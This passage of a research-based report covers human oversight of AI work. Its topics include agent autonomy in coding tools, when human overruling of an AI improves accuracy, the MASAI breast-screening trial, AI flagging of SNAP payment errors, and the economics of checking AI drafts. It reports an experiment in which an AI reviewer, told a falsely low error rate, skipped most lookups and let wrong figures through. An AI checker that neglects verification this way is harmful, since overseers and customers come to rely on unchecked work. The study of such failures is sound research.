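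All of these records come from companies that sell the products they measure, and automated classifiers did most of the sorting. The two companies agree that delegation to agents is growing, but neither can observe what happens to the work after it leaves the product.

### From approving each action to watching the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents across millions of interactions. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users can approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in over 40%.

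Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step (the role Baum and Laux call a gate) and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong (a switch).

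Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns, with around ten actions in each. A person who approved every action would therefore make about 40 decisions per session, many of them about trivial edits. Anthropic also found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks on its API, but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes misclassified actions as involving a person.

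It is harder to tell how closely the experienced users are watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they still leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. If interruptions are spread evenly, an experienced user has a 31% chance of interrupting at least once in a four-turn session, compared with 19% for a beginner. Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

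Both trends have other possible explanations. Some people probably get tired of the default setting and turn it off. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of how closely anyone watches. The two rates are also averages over all of a user's sessions, so they don't show that people interrupt more in the sessions where they have approved everything in advance.

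Anthropic's interpretation is probably right for a good share of users, but the change is smaller than "from review to monitoring" suggests. A programmer who lets the agent run for 20 minutes without approving each action can still read the finished code, run the tests and decline to release it. That programmer skips 40 small checks but keeps a large one at the end, as in the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe.

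Whether a person can safely stop approving an agent's actions depends largely on whether the finished work can be checked before anyone relies on it. Software engineering accounted for almost half of agent actions on Anthropic's API, and software is unusually easy to test in this way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which the electricity office's agent does all day. Programmers' habits are therefore weak evidence that the office's clerk could safely stop approving refunds. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

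### Where the overlap is heading

The overlap between the tasks people and AI do may widen, as AI enters more tasks and people keep doing them too. Sharing may instead be a short stage before AI takes a task over, as Susskind's idea of task encroachment would suggest. Or people and AI may settle into a new and lasting division of the work, with people setting the goals and checking the results.

Widening and takeover are easy to confuse, because AI enters new tasks under both. If tasks enter and leave the overlap at a steady rate, its size is

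shared tasks = tasks that AI enters per year × years that each one stays shared

The number of tasks that people and AI share can fall even as AI spreads faster. In an invented example, if AI enters 20 tasks a year and people share each for five years, the number of shared tasks levels off at 100. If AI then enters 40 a year but people stay involved in each for only two years, the number settles at 80. Researchers have to follow the same tasks over time to see whether AI is joining people in more tasks or replacing them. They also have to check whether the part of each task that people keep is shrinking, which would distinguish a takeover from a lasting new division of work.

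By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs. Three months later that figure had barely changed, and almost all the tasks in the new sample had appeared in earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such large multiples usually reflect a very small starting number, but use is clearly growing. The overlap between human and AI work is growing mainly because more workers are using AI for tasks that others already used it for, and less because AI is being used for new tasks.

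AI is taking over work from people fastest in AI research itself. Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It was not yet fully autonomous in any area the company measured, so people were still involved, but they had much less to do.

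Elsewhere, AI seems to be taking over small tasks more often than whole jobs. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. Of 100 internal tools that the interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated something that people used to do by hand, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Only two businesses said that someone had lost a job because AI eliminated their role, though about two-thirds said they had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The low number of lost jobs is poor evidence that AI isn't taking over tasks, because a job can lose several tasks and survive. The sample is varied but not representative, and every business in it is a paying customer.

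In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. People's contribution seems to matter to the results, because sessions succeeded more often when users knew more about the task. When Claude rated a user as a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. For users with at least intermediate knowledge, the figure was 28% to 33%, even after Anthropic compared only similar kinds of work.

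In the interviews too, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. One law firm paired junior staff with senior colleagues to review AI drafts. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions at Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. But access to AI doesn't reorganise work by itself. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Dillon and colleagues in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, but there was little evidence that their mix of tasks changed.

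On balance, the data so far best fit a new division of work between people and AI, at least in programming, where they are most detailed. But the data are biased towards that conclusion because Anthropic's study of planning and execution covers only interactive sessions, in which someone is by definition giving instructions. It leaves out the substantial share of Claude Code activity that runs without a person in the conversation, which would include any tasks that people have stopped doing altogether.

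The 70% is also an average over seven months, so it can't show whether the division is stable. Repeating the measurement every few months on comparable tasks, with the unattended work included, would provide the most useful new evidence. The division is probably lasting if people's share of planning decisions stays around 70% while the models improve. If that share falls towards the 20% they keep in execution, AI is taking over planning as well, but later than execution.

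## What a second judge adds when one of the two is an AI

A person who checks an AI's decision is a second judge of the same case, and each can catch mistakes that the other misses. But when they disagree, someone has to choose between their answers, and that choice can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When overruling the AI helps

Suppose the electricity office's AI decides whether each customer who asks for a refund is owed one, and the clerk can overrule it. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the clerk overrules the AI, one of them is right and the other is wrong. A correct overruling removes an error, and a mistaken one adds an error. If v is the share of decisions that the clerk overrules, and q is the share of those in which the clerk is right, then

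final accuracy = AI's accuracy + v × (2q − 1)

The last term is positive only when q is above one half. Overruling therefore helps only if the clerk is right in more than half of the overruled cases. (With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong, and the clerk has to be right more often than the AI in those cases.)

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows more generally that a person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone only if at least one of them can identify and correct the other's errors. Researchers call this gain in accuracy synergy.

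Suppose the office receives 1,000 requests. The AI is right about 95% of them and the clerk about 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the requests the clerk gets wrong than on the rest.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 |
| AI wrong | 45 | 5 |

The clerk and the AI disagree on 140 requests, and the AI is right in 95 of those. If the clerk's decision always stands, the clerk fixes 45 errors but introduces 95, so the office gets 900 decisions right, compared with 950 using the AI alone.

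The loss of 50 occurs whether or not the errors are independent. In any set of yes-or-no cases, the disagreements in which the AI is right outnumber those in which the person is right by the difference in their total scores. A person who is less accurate than the AI can therefore help only by overruling it selectively. If the clerk overrules the AI in only 40 cases and is right in 30 of them, the office gets 970 decisions right.

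Being selective is easiest when the person knows something the AI doesn't. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. Researchers still call these "broken leg" cases. In the electricity office, the clerk might have heard that a storm damaged the meters in one street.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to vary a lot in how well they choose when to override an algorithm. American judges often receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed the early evidence and concluded that people typically make the wrong decisions about when to depart from algorithmic advice. Judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. A newer review,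 *Man and machine* (2026), describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at picking out what mattered in information the algorithm did not use.

An employer can find out which kind of reviewer it has by recording every overruling and auditing a sample. This works for refunds, where an auditor can look up the meter readings, but less well for detention, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

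### A third reader and shared mistakes

The office could also ask somebody else to settle the disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie.

If the second clerk is also right 90% of the time, that clerk settles 126 of the 140 disputed requests correctly. Adding the 855 that the first clerk and the AI both got right gives 981 correct decisions and 19 errors, compared with 50 errors for the AI alone. This takes 140 extra human judgements. A majority vote of three such clerks would get 972 right and need 2,180 human judgements in total, even if the third clerk looked only at cases where the first two disagreed.

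Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, faked videos, geopolitical forecasts and rearrests. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It is harder, however, to outperform the AI alone.

In the office example, the second clerk has to be right in more than 95 of the 140 disputed cases (68%) for the arrangement to beat the AI alone. That is well below 90%, but disputed requests are probably harder than average. The arrangement also depends on the clerk and the AI making different mistakes. If they misread the same confusing tariff, they agree on the wrong answer and the second clerk never sees the case. The table keeps both accuracies fixed and changes only how many requests both get wrong.

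| Both wrong | Disagreements | First clerk right in | Correct if first clerk always wins | Correct if second clerk settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent errors) | 140 | 45 | 900 | 981 |
| 30 | 90 | 20 | 900 | 961 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 900 | 945 |

In the last row, the clerk made every mistake that the AI made, plus 50 others. The second clerk therefore has no chance to correct any of the AI's mistakes, and the result is worse than the AI's 950.

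Fortunately, people and AI systems do seem to make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared two possible partners for the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6: committees of people working without AI, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. The committees were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets. (This also matters when a firm uses one AI to check another.)

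AI errors that people can correct are scarce, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its datasets, the AI was right and the person wrong substantially more often than the reverse. A reviewer has to pick out the few useful corrections from many that seem right but would introduce errors.

This gets harder as the AI improves. If the office's AI goes from 95% to 99% accuracy and errors stay independent, the clerk is right in 9 of 108 disagreements, or 8%, down from 32%. Even the second clerk stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes about 98.8%. At 99%, two clerks who agree against the AI will be right about 8 times in 1,000 requests and wrong about 10 times.

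*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. A person with AI help does better than either would alone only when the AI's ability falls within a range. Below that range, people lose more by misusing weak advice than they gain from it. Above it, they would do better to leave the decision to the AI. The range narrows as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information, partly because people treat the AI's agreement as new evidence when it comes from facts they have already considered.

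### What experiments have found

The best-known summary of the early experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of scores.

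| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

A person and an AI together usually beat people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. The gains came where people were more accurate than the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the overruling rule would predict this if more accurate people are also better at choosing when to overrule.

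Two tasks with the same design, both from one of the experiments, illustrate the difference. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. People replaced more right AI answers than wrong ones in the hotel task, and more wrong ones than right ones in the bird task.

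The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), but that figure was not statistically different from zero and came from only 34 results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work lets the human and the AI each do the part they do better.

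Nearly all those experiments predate modern language models, so the meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer version by the same researchers that AI agents update automatically, covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better by itself (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern by chance.

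Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it is plausible, because dividing the task leaves fewer disagreements to settle.

### Doctors with and without AI

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

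*From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial with 70 clinicians, changed how the clinician and the AI worked together. Each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not statistically significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI.

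So a better procedure can recover much of what doctors lose by ignoring good advice, though the two trials also used different models and cases. Neither trial found that the doctor improved on the AI. Written cases also make this hard to do, because the doctor has the same information as the AI and can't examine the patient.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to ordinary practice by having doctors hold simulated consultations. The researchers counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. AI help raised adjusted accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%, a large benefit for patients who would otherwise see an unaided doctor. But comparing doctors with and without AI doesn't show whether the doctor adds anything to the AI, and a hospital needs to know that when deciding which of them should make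 the final diagnosis.

### Centaur chess

In 1998, the year after he lost to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Such human-computer teams became known as centaurs. In 2005, two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than strength at chess. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position, and a person reviewing an AI's judgments needs the same skill to choose when to overrule it.

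Centaurs, teams of a person and a chess program, have largely lost their advantage over programs playing alone. For years people cited that advantage as proof that a person and a machine would always beat a machine alone. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a person who rejects a program's move is far more likely to have misunderstood the position than to have found a better move. People can still choose the programs and decide how long to run them, but they can add little to the choice of a move.

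In their analysis of seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a related "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can erode people's corrections and prevent synergy. They also found that synergy is still possible despite automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, if the person and the AI make different enough errors.

Chess is an extreme case because everything that matters is on the board, so a human player has no relevant information that the AI lacks. A clerk who can phone the customer may keep an advantage on some requests long after the AI has become better at the rest, but would lose that advantage if the office let the AI phone customers too.

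### The MASAI trial

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, breast screening has some of the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians. It is also a useful test of a second judge because, in European programmes, two radiologists already normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). If they find something suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after reading a higher-risk scan they could turn on marks showing where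 the AI had found something suspicious.

The *Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In the table, sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The first two rows come from Hernström and colleagues, and the rest come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

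| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that with AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found more cancers without more false alarms. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was no more than 20% worse than double reading on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. AI support met that standard, with plausible results ranging from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The paper also announced 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but that claim is too strong because the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

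Screening with AI support was more sensitive and found 76 more cancers, but it was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds. If the extra cancers had all been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found only at a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer, which is reassuring, but longer follow-up is needed to show how much earlier detection benefits patients.

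The trial also contains a good example of people overruling an AI. The AI marked 655 scans as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, which means that they dismissed about 400 of the AI's warnings. Even if every one of the 82 interval cancers had been among those 400 women, the radiologists would have been right in about 80% of the dismissals, judged by what doctors found before the next round. That is far above one half. (A missed cancer costs much more than an unnecessary recall, so one half is too low a standard here, but the true figure is probably well above 80% too.)

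MASAI is strong evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most scans. For about nine women in ten, one radiologist with AI support took the place of two, and the programme as a whole did no worse on any of the main measures. The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from marking them, because the AI did both. It also took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as an outside radiologist pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

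Another programme would have to adjust the system to its own scans. The makers had set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would get a 10, but in the trial only 7.2% did. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran a different system at 12 British sites, where the live data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the threshold for raising an alarm.

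The trial provides much less evidence about removing the first reader, since at least one radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. No group of women in MASAI had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how many of the AI's errors that one radiologist caught.

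*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, which was within the trial's margin for being no worse. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more than two radiologists. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which scans the AI rated low-risk were treated as normal and no radiologist read them. This cut the workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and on that measure the method failed the trial's test of being no worse than double reading.

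In both trials, radiologists also read every scan in the usual way, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone. The results are encouraging for removing the first reader from some scans, but they don't yet include follow-up of women screened that way comparable to what MASAI provides for removing the second reader. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Spanish researchers want more work on the legal and safety questions.

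### When the AI checks the person

People can also do the work first and have an AI look for their mistakes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers looked at the scan again. The AI could not recall anyone by itself.

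An AI that overruled people directly would need to be right in more than half of the cases it changed. An AI that only raises flags can be worth having even if most of them are wrong, as long as the errors it finds are serious enough, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of somebody's time. The risk is that reviewers spend so long on false alarms that they start dismissing the real ones.

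American food benefits are a large potential use for such a checker. States decide how much each household receives under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), and they sometimes pay too much or too little. The federal government has so far covered the full cost of the benefits, but from October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of the benefits they pay out will have to cover part of the cost, which could exceed a billion dollars a year in some states. Many states are therefore interested in having experienced staff check cases before paying, but they have too few staff to check every case.

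*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used past audits to simulate three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks households' cases by their risk of error, and a reviewer searches the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay slip. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk, and then search cases without flags.

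| Method | States brought below 6%, of 27 above it |
|---|---|
| Risk scores only | 25 |
| AI flags only | 19 |
| Both | 26 |

The 27 include the District of Columbia, which no method brought below the threshold. Where risk scores alone and the combined method both reached the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags point to a real error, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of those, which makes 7.7 corrections an hour. Searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and finds an error half the time when there is one, so a reviewer could correct at most 3 parts an hour even if every part contained an error, and most don't. Nobody has yet measured whether a language model can flag errors this accurately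 in real SNAP files. The combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but a trial with real files would be much better evidence.

The simulation also assumes that the AI can't see income that an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file reveals it. A caseworker who reads the same file misses it too, so the two agree on the wrong payment, and only someone who looks beyond the file can find the mistake. In California, reviewing only the flagged cases quickly brought the error rate below 6%. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6% after reviewers had corrected every error the AI could detect, so they had to search cases it had not flagged.

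## When checking an AI's work is worth its cost

A reviewer can correct more errors than they introduce and still take more time than they save. If the electricity office's clerk spends an hour finding a mistake that would have taken ten minutes to fix later, the customer gets a better reply, but the office loses 50 minutes.

### The break-even error rate

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when a check pays for a single draft. Lijo, an independent researcher, built the model on search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. (The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors and then spent two minutes bandaging his throat.)

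Suppose the office's AI drafts contract letters to business customers, and a wrong figure in one of them takes ten hours to sort out.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of drafts that contain an error | varies |
| k | Average time to find an error, if there is one | 5 minutes |
| R | Time to repair an error once found | 10 minutes |
| c | Time lost later if the error escapes | 600 minutes |

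The clerk doesn't know where the error is, so the chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off:

chance of finding an error within V minutes = 1 − e^(−V/k)

With k at 5 minutes, the clerk finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Checking a draft for V minutes therefore costs, on average,

V + q × (chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c)

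At the start of the check, each minute has a chance of about q / k of turning up an error. Finding one saves c − R minutes, because the office pays for the repair instead of the consequences. Checking is worth starting if q × (c − R) / k is more than 1, which gives

break-even error rate = k / (c − R)

In the example, the break-even error rate is 5 / 590, or 0.85%. If more than about 1 draft in 118 contains an error, the clerk should check them. If fewer do, the office saves time by sending them unread. The break-even rate falls as errors take longer to sort out, from 10% for an error that takes one hour to 0.08% for one that takes 100 hours.

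### Faster but not cleaner

The longer the clerk checks, the less likely the draft is to contain an undiscovered error, and the less another minute of checking is worth. The clerk should stop when that likelihood falls to the break-even rate, which takes k × ln(q / break-even rate) minutes.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Letters sent with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
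| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 2%, the office saves 13.5 minutes of checking per letter, but just as many wrong letters reach customers. A clerk who weighs costs correctly checks less as the AI improves, which cancels out the gain in accuracy. The letters become more accurate only once the AI's error rate drops below break-even and the clerk stops checking.

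Each tenfold fall in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the rate stays above break-even. When the stakes are high enough, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy therefore saves as much checking as going from 90% to 99%, although the benchmark score rises by 0.9 points instead of 9.

Nobody has yet tested on human workers whether escaped errors stay constant. The result also depends on the clerk checking less as the AI improves. An office that always spent ten minutes on each letter would send out fewer errors as the AI improved, but would waste more time checking letters that had no errors.

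### What over-trust costs

Suppose the AI makes errors in 30% of drafts, but the clerk believes it makes them in only 3%. The clerk checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and 8.5% of the letters go out with errors instead of 0.85%. The clerk appears to save about 12 minutes per letter, which includes the time not spent repairing missed errors. But after dealing with the extra errors, the office has lost 33.5 minutes per letter overall. In general, a worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks, loses k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

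In the same example, overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten wastes only 7 minutes per letter, so it is better to trust the AI too little than too much. A manager who times the clerk will conclude the opposite, because the effects of a missed error appear later and often in another department.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. One model drafted short briefs with nine figures from three companies' financial filings, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

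When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either nothing or everything, switching from nothing to everything between error rates of 2% and 5%. At 10% and above, it checked every line and caught every error.

Lijo then took 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of them. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was given the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes per draft but lost 135. Warning the reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

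The experiment involved one reviewer model with its costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people, but it is a useful warning for firms that use one AI to check another. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so all the harm came from lines it didn't look up. Pasting a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure into a reviewer's instructions could make it skip most checks.

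The evidence from people is older and harder to interpret. In an experiment first published in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did badly at it. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time, while those without AI took 38 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to undo. The consultants with GPT-4 may have trusted it too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

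### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that every repair works, and that the clerk decides in advance how long to check. If the clerk instead stops at the first error, a better AI makes the letters slightly worse, with 0.84% of them wrong when the AI's error rate is 2% and 0.60% when it is 30%. When Lijo changed the curve for how quickly people find errors, the share of wrong letters was no longer constant either. However, over-trust still made the work both faster and worse in 11 of those 12 comparisons, and it didn't make the work slower or better in any of them.

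Some errors can't be found by reading the draft. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) independently derive much the same threshold in *Queue & AI*, and elsewhere in their model they allow for errors that no amount of review removes. If a fifth of the AI's errors in the example are of this kind, 2.85% of letters go out wrong when the AI's error rate is 10%, and 1.85% when it is 5%. A better AI then does reduce the share of letters that go out wrong, because it makes fewer of the errors that the clerk can't catch.

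The model also assumes that the checker cares about the full loss from a missed error. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show that handing work to AI can benefit the worker and harm the employer. If the clerk in the example cares about only a tenth of the ten hours the office loses to an error, the clerk's break-even rate is 10%. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the office would want the clerk to spend 12.3 minutes checking each letter, but the clerk would not check at all. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also find that a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can cause a sudden switch between checking and not checking.

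Finally, a clerk can't always check for just a minute or two. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for reviews with a fixed cost, after which some errors remain. Review is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is higher than

error rate after review + cost of the review / cost of an error

If a review takes 15 minutes, an error costs 600, and 1% of reviewed items are still wrong, the threshold is 3.5%, about four times the rate in the first example.

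Most of these changes raise the break-even rate, so k / (c − R) tends to overstate the case for checking. Several errors in one draft would lower the rate, since one check could then find more of them. The least certain number is usually c, because few offices record what an escaped error costs them. Doubling c roughly halves the break-even rate.

### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

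An office that wants to stop checking has to show that its AI's error rate is below break-even. An AI with error rate q gets through n audits in a row without a mistake with probability (1 − q)^n. At 0.85%, that probability falls to 5% after 352 audits. If auditors have checked 352 drafts and found nothing wrong, the office can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below break-even. As a rule of thumb,

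clean audits needed = 3 / break-even error rate

The audits have to be more thorough than an ordinary check. In the example, a 15-minute audit finds 95% of errors, and 352 of them take 88 hours. If the auditors find one error, the office needs about 560 audits in total, with no other errors. Many AI systems that are good enough would fail. An AI with half the break-even error rate has a 22% chance of passing 352 audits without an error, and one with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. For errors that each lose the office 100 hours, it would need about 3,600 audits without an error.

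A few runs without damage are weak evidence that an AI agent will do no damage in later runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of AI agents on office tasks, reports many tasks on which an agent did no damage in 8 runs. The true rate of damage on such a task could still be as high as 36.9%. After 16 runs without damage, it could still be as high as 20.6%.

The audits also have to be independent. In *VeRA* (2026), experts found no errors in 209 computer-generated variants of mathematics problems, which puts the error rate below 1.4%. But variants of the same problem can share a mistake, and counting each family of problems once raises that upper limit to 2.0%. In the electricity office, 352 letters about the same tariff change would count as far fewer than 352 independent audits.

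Lijo's own experiment has this weakness. The model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Lijo concludes that the office in the experiment could have skipped the review, because the break-even error rate of 4.5% requires only about 67 audits without an error. But the 140 briefs came from 20 sets of filings, as Lijo acknowledges. If each set counts once, the error rate could be as high as 14%, so the evidence is too weak to justify skipping the review.

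An audit result applies only to the kind of case the auditors saw. *ASSERT* (2026) points out that a larger sample does not fix this. An office that finds no errors in its letters to shops, however many it audits, has learned little about its letters to factories with several meters. The result may also stop applying if the AI changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that model updates, and even small changes to the instructions, can alter how reliable an agent is. An office that sends 150 contract letters a month needs more than two months to collect 352 audits, and its supplier may have replaced the model by then.

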